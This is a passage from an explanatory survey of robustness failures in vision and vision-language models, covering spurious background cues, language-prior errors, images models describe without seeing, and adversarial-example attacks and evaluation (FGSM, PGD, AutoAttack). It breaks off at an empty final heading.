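Kirichenko and colleagues found a cheaper remedy. The last layer of a classifier takes the features that the earlier layers have computed and adds them up, with a weight for each, to get a score for every class. Their method, deep feature reweighting, changes nothing else:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way on all the training pictures.
2. Throw away the last layer.
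3. Run a small set of other pictures, with equal numbers from every group, through the remaining layers and record their features.
4. Fit a new last layer to these features, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero.

They repeat the last step on ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights. The table compares this method with group DRO and with a simpler method that draws training images equally often from every group. The two studies trained their own standard networks, so each remedy has its own baseline.

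| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (group DRO study) | 63.7% | 97.0% | 47.8% | 94.9% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 88.0% | 95.1% | 83.3% | 92.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| Standard (last-layer study) | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

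Equal sampling provides most of the benefit by itself. Every remedy lowers average accuracy somewhat, which is expected because the background is informative when 95% of the birds appear where one expects them. The baselines also differ by 11 points on Waterbirds, so the size of an improvement depends a good deal on how well the standard network was tuned.

Last-layer retraining has an advantage that the table does not show. Its balanced pictures come from the validation set, which contains more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that competing methods also use these pictures to choose their settings, and argue that anyone who has such pictures should train on them.

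If a new last layer is enough, the earlier layers must already have computed features that separate the two kinds of bird. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by testing networks on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on the usual 95% mixture scored 73.8% in its worst group on ordinary Waterbirds pictures and 93.7% on the grey background. They also trained a network on data where every waterbird was on water and every landbird was on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the ordinary pictures but 94% on the grey background, about as good as a network trained on evenly mixed backgrounds.

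They found that a network's class score is roughly the score for the bird plus the score for the background. Suppose positive scores mean "waterbird", a gull contributes +2, and a forest contributes −3. The total is −1, so the network answers "landbird". On a grey background, the forest's −3 is gone, so the total is +2 and the network correctly answers "waterbird". Retraining shrinks the background's contribution and leaves the bird's in place.

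These networks had trained on ImageNet first and could have learned about birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by training small networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a coat or dress in the bottom half. The garment determined the label, and the digit always matched it. When the digit and garment later disagreed, the network scored 0% in its worst group, so it was relying entirely on the digit. A new classifier fitted to its features could still tell coats from dresses. Cars and trucks are much harder to tell apart than two digits, and when they replaced the clothes, the features were good enough only if the training data included some mismatched images.

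A network that relies on a spurious cue has often, but not always, learned the right features too. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. Fitting a new classifier to features from all the layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

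### Do the benchmarks agree?

Published results conflict on which of these remedies works best. Bell and colleagues compared published scores for 22 methods across benchmarks and found that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds correlates negatively with worst-group accuracy on NICO++, another set of photographs. Last-layer retraining had the best of these scores on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++. In their own runs, a different method came first on Waterbirds.

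They propose that a useful benchmark should meet three conditions: standard training does clearly worse on some groups than on others, different remedies get different scores, and the benchmark ranks remedies much as other benchmarks of similar problems do. A test of ImageNet backgrounds failed all three. Its groups differed by less than a point under standard training, so there was no clearly worse group for a remedy to improve.

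The third condition requires some way of telling which benchmarks are similar. Bell and colleagues measure how much of a benchmark's difficulty is due to the spurious correlation:

*K* = log [ *P*(correct labels in the worst group, according to a reweighted model) / *P*(the same labels, according to a standard model) ]

The reweighted model has the same architecture as the standard one, but its training weights each image in inverse proportion to the size of its group. If the worst group is hard because of the spurious cue, reweighting should help there and *K* should be high. *K* is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.35 for CheXpert, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++.

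That could resolve the conflict. NICO++ is a hard test, with worst-group scores averaging 37.8%, but apparently for reasons other than a spurious cue, so there is no particular reason to expect a remedy for spurious cues to do well on it. The argument is a little circular, because reweighting is itself one of those remedies. A low *K* could also mean that a harmful cue is present and reweighting failed to deal with it. Bell and colleagues got nearly the same values using group DRO, but that method relies on the same group labels and the same general idea.

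They advise computing *K* for one's own data and choosing the method that does best on the benchmark with the closest value. They tried this on Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from around the world. The chosen method reached 59.3% accuracy in the worst region, compared with 58.7% for the method that was best on average across all benchmarks. This small gain suggests that the choice of method hardly matters for some real problems.

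### Backgrounds and web-trained models

Group DRO and last-layer retraining both require someone to name the misleading cue in advance, which is a lot of work for a large dataset. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes 322 spurious cues in ImageNet, such as the jet of water that usually accompanies a fireboat. The paper measures their effect with pictures collected for 100 classes, each showing the cue without the object. Networks that had also trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version with many more classes, depended less on these cues, but the effect remained strong for some classes, including flagpoles and bookshops.

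A zero-shot model such as CLIP can classify Waterbirds images without training on the skewed set. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. For landbirds, it scored 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. CLIP must have learned to associate birds with their backgrounds from the web, where most photographs of ducks presumably also show water.

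According to *From What to How* (2025), CLIP is better than linear classifiers at telling true members of a class from pictures that show only an accompanying cue, and larger CLIP models are better at this than smaller ones. CLIP has more trouble with ambiguous names (a crane can be a bird or a machine) and writing inside the picture than with such cues.

CounterAnimal, a 2024 dataset, tests the background cue with real photographs instead of composites. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as covering 45 kinds of animal, with pictures from the nature-observation app iNaturalist. One part shows the animals in their typical surroundings and the other in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. Every CLIP model in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) was at least 5 points less accurate on the pictures with unusual surroundings.

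The grass may not explain the gap. The same study also ran the models with a method that isolates the animal from its background. This should have closed the gap if the background were the cause, but the gap stayed at about 10 points for one model and 6 for another. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) comes to a similar conclusion by masking regions of the picture and recording how CLIP's answer changes. It attributes the errors mainly to unusual viewpoints, confusion between similar species and differences in scale, which could arise if, for example, the polar bears on grass were further from the camera.

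CounterAnimal is therefore good evidence that CLIP does worse on animals in unusual places, but weaker evidence that CLIP relies on backgrounds. Waterbirds images look unnatural, but because the dataset swaps only the background, a drop in accuracy is easier to attribute to the background.

### Robots that take the camera view for the task

Robot training data often comes from a few laboratories, each with its own cameras and tasks, so a scene's appearance can reveal the task. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reproduced this correlation in simulation. During training, a policy saw one group of tasks only from the left and another only from the right. At test time, they swapped the views and gave the policy its instructions as usual.

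An ordinary policy never completed the task it was instructed to do. An unfamiliar view could have caused this failure even if the policy had not learned a shortcut. But the policy scored 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1, for carrying out the tasks associated with that view, which shows that the robot could still act but followed the camera angle instead of the instruction.

As a remedy, Kim and colleagues first train two video encoders. One learns to give similar representations to the same stretch of action under different visual conditions, and the other to different actions under the same conditions. Further training pushes the two kinds of representation apart. The policy then predicts the first encoder's representation of the next few moments of the task and bases its movements partly on that prediction. With the views swapped, the policy succeeded at 58% of its tasks, and its score for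 following the view fell to 0.05.

They also tested it on LIBERO-Plus, the robot benchmark with altered scenes. The middle row below shows a simpler policy trained on the same altered videos but without the separate representations.

| Policy | Original scene | New camera view | New lighting | New background | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 10.4% | 76.8% | 93.6% | 49.9% |
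| Simpler policy, same videos | 82.0% | 39.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 6.3% |
| Kim and colleagues' policy | 81.6% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 70.0% | 68.7% |

The simpler policy was also trained on more varied videos, so they alone do not explain the improvement. However, the changes in the test resemble those in the training videos, which also included new viewpoints, new surroundings and degraded images. OpenVLA-OFT would still be the better choice for a robot whose camera never moves, because it succeeds more often in the original scene, under new lighting and against new backgrounds.

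## Do multimodal models answer from the image or from what is usually true?

The wording of a question can also be a misleading cue. A VLM that answers from its language prior will usually be right, so testers can detect that it ignores the image only when the image shows something unusual or when they remove it.

### From pixels to an answer

*Scaling Test-Time Robustness of Vision-Language Models via Self-Critical Inference Framework* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the connector in a VLM turns the encoder's features for each image patch into tokens like those the language model uses for words. The language model then uses these tokens and the question to compute a score (a logit) for every possible next token.

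If a model says "four" when asked how many legs a dog has in a photograph edited to show five, the error could come from any of several stages, and the answer alone doesn't reveal which. Software may shrink the picture until two legs merge. The encoder learned from captions, which rarely count a dog's legs, so its training did little to make it represent the number. Some connectors merge neighbouring patches to save computation, which can also lose the extra leg. Even if the information reaches the language model, "four" may still get the highest score, because it is the right number for nearly every dog in the model's training text.

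*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an account of why training might produce a model that ignores images. Let *A* be the answer, *Q* the question and *V* the image, and let *H* be the average uncertainty about the answer given what follows the bar:

*β* = *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

The best possible model that ignores the image has a training loss exactly *β* higher than the best possible model overall. If 95% of the bananas in the training data are yellow, the rest are green, and the photograph always shows the color, *β* is about 0.29 bits. If half were green, it would be 1 bit. When *β* is small, using the image lowers the training loss only slightly. The language model also starts out good at predicting answers from text, which leaves the visual part only a weak error signal to learn from. This doesn't show that any particular model ignores the image.

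### Look-alike pairs and simple shapes

In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong, Liu and colleagues looked for failures in the image encoder. They searched for pairs of pictures that CLIP represents almost identically but an encoder trained without captions represents differently. People then wrote questions about the visible differences. In the resulting test, called MMVP, a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures. With two options per question, random guessing scores 25% on average. A model that answers from the question alone gives the same answer for both pictures and scores zero.

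A model can't score well on the pairs by relying on a language prior, but a low score doesn't prove that the encoder lost the detail. Tong and colleagues compared CLIP's embeddings of whole images, whereas a VLM typically receives features for every patch, and those may still differ between the two images in a pair.

Questions about simple geometry also remove the familiar answer. *Vision Language Models Are Blind* (2024) tested models on tasks such as judging whether two circles overlap or counting how often two lines cross. General knowledge doesn't help with these tasks, so errors are more likely to come from perception. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) report that average accuracy was 58.07% and that models counted better when the shapes were further apart.

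Newer models do much better. Qwen, Alibaba's model developer, reports 75.8% for GPT-5-mini, 85.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 96.7% to 97.0% for three of its own Qwen3.5 models. However, a program can generate unlimited practice images of this kind. The same three Qwen models scored at most 44.6% on BabyVision, a test of visual reasoning meant to depend little on language, so near-perfect results on lines and circles don't mean that a model has mastered elementary visual tasks in general.

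### Familiar objects with one thing changed

Vo and colleagues tested models on images that contradict the language prior. They had one AI model list 100 well-known animals and another draw each animal and add a leg. After discarding unclear pictures, they had 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They made similar changes to logos, flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

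Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, all from the first half of 2025 or slightly earlier, each scored 100% on unaltered pictures of familiar subjects.

| Altered pictures | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Birds with three legs | 1.01% |
| Mammals with five legs | 2.50% |
| Car logos | 0.44% |
| Shoe logos | 17.57% |
| All seven subjects | 17.05% |

The models gave the familiar fact in 75.70% of all answers, whereas poor counting alone would produce scattered wrong answers. Writing the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas", lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points, which also suggests that knowledge from text was overriding the image. Varying the picture size from 384 to 1,152 pixels made little difference, so lost resolution is an unlikely explanation.

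Knowledge from text can't explain all of these errors. The seventh subject was a grid of dice or tally marks, invented for the test, in which one cell broke the pattern. Models often answered as if that cell followed the pattern, although they could not have read about the grid anywhere. Blanking out the background of altered pictures raised accuracy by 21.09 points. Evidently, the surroundings in a picture can also lead models to the usual answer.

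### Objects that are not in the picture

A VLM can also report an object that isn't in the picture, an error researchers call object hallucination. For example, it might mention a fork because the picture shows a plate. Checking free descriptions for such errors is laborious, so many tests use yes-or-no questions instead. POPE (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) has equal numbers of questions about present and absent objects. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most common objects, or from those that often appear alongside what is in the picture. Extra errors on the last kind suggest that the model relies on which objects usually occur together.

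The balance between present and absent objects matters because some models tend to say yes whatever the question. For example, a hypothetical model might say yes for 95 of 100 present objects and 40 of 100 absent ones. It finds 95% of the present objects (its recall), but only 95 of its 135 yes answers are right (a precision of 70%). Its accuracy is 77.5%, and it says yes 67.5% of the time, although only 50% of the objects are present. A model that always said yes would have perfect recall but only 50% accuracy on this test. Its accuracy would be 100% if the test asked only about present objects.

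This tendency makes some tests of language priors ambiguous. Vo and colleagues also asked of their five-legged mammals, "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", and the models did poorly on that question too. A wrong "yes" could come from a prior that dogs have four legs or from a general tendency to say yes. The counting questions are better evidence of a prior, because a tendency to say yes can't produce the answer "4".

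HallusionBench is another yes-or-no test, in which people edited some of the images by hand. In a second table, Qwen reports scores of 64.1 for Claude Opus 4.5, 65.2 for GPT-5.2, 68.6 for Gemini 3 Pro and 71.4 for its own largest Qwen3.5 model. Vo and colleagues list 31.4% for the much older GPT-4V, but HallusionBench has more than one scoring rule, so the difference may overstate the progress.

### Questions that are easy for people

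*Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a wider range of tasks, using questions from students at the Swiss university EPFL. In October 2025, each student proposed five questions that looked easy for people but that frontier chatbots got wrong. After cleaning, 235 questions remained, and 43 of them combine a picture with text and require a text answer. They include reading the marked words in a word-search puzzle and finding the shortest path in a diagram. The table shows average accuracy over four attempts.

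| Model | Text-only questions | Questions with a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 70.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 63.9% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 63.9% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 71.1% | 48.3% |

The table probably exaggerates the large gains from one generation to the next. Students kept questions that the chatbots of October 2025 failed, so models from that time start at a disadvantage. Later models can fail on other questions that nobody collected. The questions with pictures also differ from the text-only questions, so the gap between the columns doesn't measure vision alone.

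The largest Qwen3.5 model was better than the smallest on text but no better on pictures. The standard errors were about 7 points, so a moderate improvement could have gone unnoticed. On the 21 picture questions that involve counting objects, no model reached 60%.

On many questions, both models could reach the right answer but did not do so every time, which average accuracy alone does not show. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave at least one right answer in four attempts on 76.7% of the picture questions, about 10 points above its average accuracy. For the smallest Qwen3.5 model in the table, the figure was 69.8%, nearly 23 points above its average.

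### A larger language model on nearly the same encoder

Many model families come in several sizes that differ mainly in the language model. Anvekar, Bardoliya and colleagues (2025) compared such sizes in *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs*. In their matching task, a model sees a celebrity's face and picks the same person from four options, two of which are similar faces. In their pointing task, it finds a given picture in a two-by-two grid. Guessing gives 25% accuracy in both. They ran each task with the original pictures, with ordinary damage such as blur, and with versions that an image generator had restyled while preserving the layout.

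| Model | Matching, original | Matching, restyled | Pointing, original | Pointing, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.7% | 22.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.2% | 10.0% | 64.8% | 29.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51.5% | 31.6% | 98.3% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.8% | 25.7% | 45.0% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.4% | 32.3% | 84.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.2% | 43.2% | 71.5% | 31.4% |
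| People | 100% | 89.1% | 100% | 87.6% |

Pointing accuracy rose from chance to 98.3% as the Qwen models got larger, although their encoders were nearly the same, so missing visual information is unlikely to explain the smallest model's failure. But matching accuracy fell by almost 27 points from the 7B to the 72B model, and Gemma's pointing also got worse at the largest size. A larger language model can use the same visual features better on one task and worse on another.

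The 72B model's matching score rose to 65.1% when the pictures had blur, noise or similar damage. Damage adds no information about a face, so at least part of the model's failure on the undamaged pictures must come from how it handles the task. A reasoning version of InternVL3.5-8B scored 4.0% on matching, far below what guessing would give, which also suggests that many of its answers were unusable for reasons other than poor vision.

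The human scores come from two annotators and 100 samples per dataset, and these models are all open-weight and from 2025. Anvekar and colleagues also used only faces and printed words. Even so, the gap on restyled faces is too large to be explained by the small human sample.

### Scores with the pictures removed

If a benchmark measures vision, a model without the visual input should do little better than guess. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models on six image and video benchmarks, with and without the visual input. Without it, the models kept 70% to 80% of their scores on average.

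That ratio includes lucky guesses. GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% on MMMU-Pro with images and 47.9% without, keeping 63% of its score. The version tested has four options per question, so random guessing would score 25%. Above that level, the model kept 22.9 of 51 points, or 45%. The same calculation gives 35% for Gemini 3 Pro. These shares are lower than the headline ratio, but still high for a benchmark whose makers had removed questions that text-only models could answer.

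Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, leaving about a quarter of each benchmark.

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | With images, remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |
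| MedXpertQA (medicine), GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy), GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |

Scores in the last column depend on more than vision. The filter keeps only the questions that every model answered wrongly without the image. Three models guessing independently among four options would remove 58% of the questions, even if every question required its image. One of these models would score 0% on the remaining questions if it ignored the images and always repeated its earlier answers, so a low score can reflect reliance on the prior as well as poor vision. This helps explain how GPT-5.1 could fall to 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing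 among five options.

Filtering changed the model rankings only by swapping second and third place on two of the three benchmarks, where the new gaps of 1 and 2 points are within sampling error. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three. There is much stronger evidence that benchmark scores overstate how much models use images than that they rank models wrongly.

How well a model can score from text alone depends on the questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters, and no image encoder, on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test, it outscored every frontier multimodal model they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A score above the radiologists' on that test is therefore not evidence of skill at reading X-rays, though the result doesn't show how ordinary models reach their answers, because they aren't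 trained this way. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports that images added between 1.2 and 77.3 points of accuracy across ten subject areas.

Models also often describe images that are missing. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models without the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With instructions typical of benchmark tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. When asked for diagnoses from missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases more often than it reported normal findings or gave no diagnosis. A model could therefore diagnose melanoma when a patient's skin photograph has failed to upload.

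GPT-5.1 scored lower on most question categories when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. Benchmark makers often use such instructions to find questions that can be answered without their images, so they may miss some of these questions. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the model exploits hidden patterns in the questions only when it answers as if it had an image. More cautious answering could also have lowered its scores.

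### Is the encoder or the language model at fault?

The results with missing images clearly involve the language model, since the encoder had nothing to process. The cause is harder to identify when there is a real image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that it is impossible to tell from an answer alone whether it came from the image, and compares responses with and without the image as a proxy.

Tang and colleagues ran a similar test on 13,251 questions from six benchmarks, counting those for which a model gave the same wrong answer to the real image and to dummy images with the content removed. There were 2,155 for LLaVA-NeXT (16%) and 1,407 for Qwen2-VL (11%). Some of these matches must be coincidences, especially on yes-or-no questions. Others could occur because the image encoder missed the relevant detail and the language model fell back on its usual answer. The count therefore measures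 how often the real image didn't change a wrong answer, but not whether the encoder or the language model was responsible.

The evidence that the encoder is at fault is strongest for details that captions seldom mention, and CLIP's look-alike pairs show that such details exist. The results on altered logos and animals, and the gains in pointing with nearly the same encoder, suggest that the language model is more at fault. Anvekar and colleagues blame both, arguing that developers enlarge the language model without training the two parts together well enough. A direct test would fit a simple classifier to the encoder's features, as in last-layer retraining. If the classifier could tell four legs from five where the full VLM could not, the encoder would not be the cause of the failure on that task.

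### Correcting answers without retraining

Visual contrastive decoding tries to subtract the language prior. The model computes its scores for the next token twice, once with the real image *v* and once with a noisy copy *v*′, and combines them:

new score = (1 + *α*) × score(*v*) − *α* × score(*v*′)

Here *α* sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a photo shows a green banana, and the model gives "yellow" a score of 3 and "green" 2.5. With the noisy copy, "yellow" still gets 3 but "green" gets only 1. If *α* is 1, the corrected scores are 6 − 3 = 3 for "yellow" and 5 − 1 = 4 for "green", so the answer changes to green. The method raises the scores of answers that the real image made more likely than the noisy copy did. It can't restore a detail that the encoder lost, because the real image and the noisy copy would then give nearly the same scores for that detail.

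Tang and colleagues extend this with several dummy images and several wordings of the question. They report that their method consistently outperforms simpler ones on LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL, and that more comparisons improve results further. Each comparison requires another run of the model, and the method needs access to the model's scores. Both test models are several generations old.

Asadi and colleagues describe a version that works on finished answers. A controlling program compares a model's answer with the answers it gives when the question is reworded and when the image is left out. In their companion study of heart images, this method eliminated descriptions of absent images without lowering diagnostic accuracy.

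Cropping and zooming address lost detail instead. In a 224-pixel picture with 16-pixel patches, a leg 16 pixels wide and 48 high fills about three patches. If a tool crops the picture to a quarter of its width and height around the leg and enlarges the crop to full size, the leg fills about 48 patches. A crop from the original file can also recover detail that the first resizing removed. For the altered animals and logos, size alone made little difference, but a crop could still help by removing the surroundings that suggest the usual answer.

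Tools for inspecting an image, such as zooming in, help only if the model uses them. Vo and colleagues found that models used their tools too little, which they attribute to overconfidence in the familiar answer. For example, a model with high confidence that dogs have four legs may answer "four" without zooming in to count them.

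## Why can a tiny, deliberate change to an image overturn the answer?

Blur, new cameras and misleading backgrounds cause errors that nobody planned. Behind an adversarial example there is someone who searched for the error. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described such inputs for deep image classifiers and gave them their name. They started with a correctly classified image *x* and looked for the smallest change *r* that would produce a chosen wrong label *l*:

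minimise ‖*r*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every pixel value of *x* + *r* between 0 and 1

Here *f* gives the network's label, and ‖*r*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a numerical optimiser.

The search succeeded for every image on every network tested. For AlexNet, it found changes that made the network classify randomly chosen photographs as ostriches. The typical change to a pixel value was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

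Random noise is far less harmful than deliberate changes. On handwritten digits, deliberate changes with a typical size of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the misclassified images form pockets close to almost every ordinary image, but that these pockets are so improbable that random sampling hardly ever lands in one.

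They also found that the changes partly carry over to other networks. They split 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained a network on each. Changes made for the first network raised the second one's error rate from 2.1% to 5.9%. When they enlarged the same changes to a typical size of 0.1, the second network's error rate was 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. The weakness therefore can't be just an accident of one training run or one set of images.

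### Small changes that add up

Early explanations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks are too linear. A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. To raise its score as much as possible within a budget of ε per pixel value, an attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. With *n* pixel values and weights of average size *m*, the score rises by

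ε × *m* × *n*

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values. Suppose each weight has a size of 0.001 and each pixel value changes by ε = 4/255 (about 0.0157). If the signs of the changes match those of the weights, the score moves by 0.0157 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 2.4. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.0157 × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.006. The matched change has nearly 400 times the effect, even though both alter every pixel value by the same amount.

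In a model that tells cows from camels, a score of 2 might correspond to an 88% probability of "cow". The directed change could lower the score to about −0.4, a probability of 41%, which would change the answer to "camel". The random change would typically move the probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Many building blocks of deep networks are nearly linear. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the network as linear near a given image and used the gradient, which measures how each pixel value affects the loss, in place of a linear model's weights. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step, changing every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. A linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s and 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on images altered with ε = 0.25. A deep network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten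 digits altered by the same amount, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This ε is large, but the digits are almost purely black and white, and people can still read them.

Training on images with random noise hardly helped. Networks trained with noise of the same maximum size as the deliberate changes still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the altered digits, depending on the kind of noise. This fits the linear explanation, because random noise almost never points in the harmful direction.

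The linear account explains how imperceptible changes can add up and why even models with no hidden layers are vulnerable, but it is incomplete. If a network were exactly linear within the perturbation budget, no attack could do better than the single-step attack, but attacks with many small steps usually do. The account also takes the weights as given. A model with more inputs could have smaller weights, so the account doesn't explain why training makes a network sensitive to so many tiny changes at once.

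### Searching within a budget

Most later work fixes the budget and looks for the most damaging image within it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write this as a constrained maximisation. For an image *x* with correct label *c*, it is

maximise *L*(*z*, *c*) over images *z*, subject to |*z*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ *z*ᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel value *i*

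where *L* is a loss that grows as the model moves away from the correct label. The standard solver is projected gradient descent (PGD), which owes much of its popularity to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
2. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
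3. Return any value that has left the permitted range to the nearest permitted value.

An attack with a budget of 4/255 can move a pixel value of 100 to anywhere from 96 to 104, and a value of 254 to anywhere from 250 to 255. It changes the image to raise the loss of a fixed network, whereas training changes the weights to lower the loss on fixed images.

Computing the gradient requires access to the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines the *white-box* setting as one in which the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and any defence, but can't predict the random choices a defence makes at test time. In the *transfer* setting, the attacker has no access to the target's gradients, so they compute the change on a different model and rely on it working on the target too. Other attacks use only the target's answers to repeated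 queries.

A targeted attack, which must make the model give one particular wrong answer, is harder than an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong answer.

### Why robust accuracy is only an upper bound

A robust accuracy figure holds only until somebody finds a stronger attack. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack can refute a defence, while its defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

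Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all reported to have white-box robustness. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, meaning that they made the gradient useless to an attacker. For example, a defence might process the image with an operation that has no usable gradient. An attack that follows the gradient then fails, although harmful images still exist within the budget. Others randomised the input, or chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded.

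Athalye and colleagues replaced the missing gradients with approximations and averaged over the random choices. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven defences and to 5% and 9% for two others, although some of the original papers had combined these defences with further protection. The seventh, tested on handwritten digits, kept 55% accuracy. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used forms of adversarial training. They kept 47% and 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the second with a limit on changes to the image that was half as large.

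Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack is failing because the defence obscures the gradient. One is that a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate, which should be impossible for a good attack, because every image within the smaller budget is also within the larger one. Another is that an attack without access to the gradient beats one that has it. Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case of obfuscation, so a defence can pass all the checks and still be weak.

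### AutoAttack and RobustBench

PGD can also fail by accident. Croce and Hein identified two causes: a fixed step size and a loss that can stop providing useful gradients. Suppose a network's scores for its top three classes are 10, 8 and 2, so the usual formula gives the first class a probability of 88%. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the network's answers, but the probability now rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient of the standard loss becomes zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the network looks robust even if it isn't.

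Croce and Hein's alternative loss divides the correct class's lead by the gap between the first and third scores. In the example, this gives (10 − 8)/(10 − 2), or 0.25, both before and after the multiplication. They also wrote a version of PGD that reduces its own step size when progress stalls. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best ordinary version of PGD with the standard loss, and 48.5% with both changes.

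AutoAttack combines two versions of an improved PGD with two existing attacks, one of which uses no gradients. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. If one attack succeeds on 40 of 100 images and another on 35, with 25 in common, together they succeed on 50. The attacks run with fixed settings, so a researcher can't weaken the test by tuning it badly.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10% lower. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences but don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

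*RobustBench* (2020) turned this test into a public leaderboard. By 2022 it covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). It listed each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known estimate of its accuracy under attack, because specialised attacks fool some models more often than AutoAttack does. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness, but notes that it includes no ordinary models for comparison.

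### Bugs or features?

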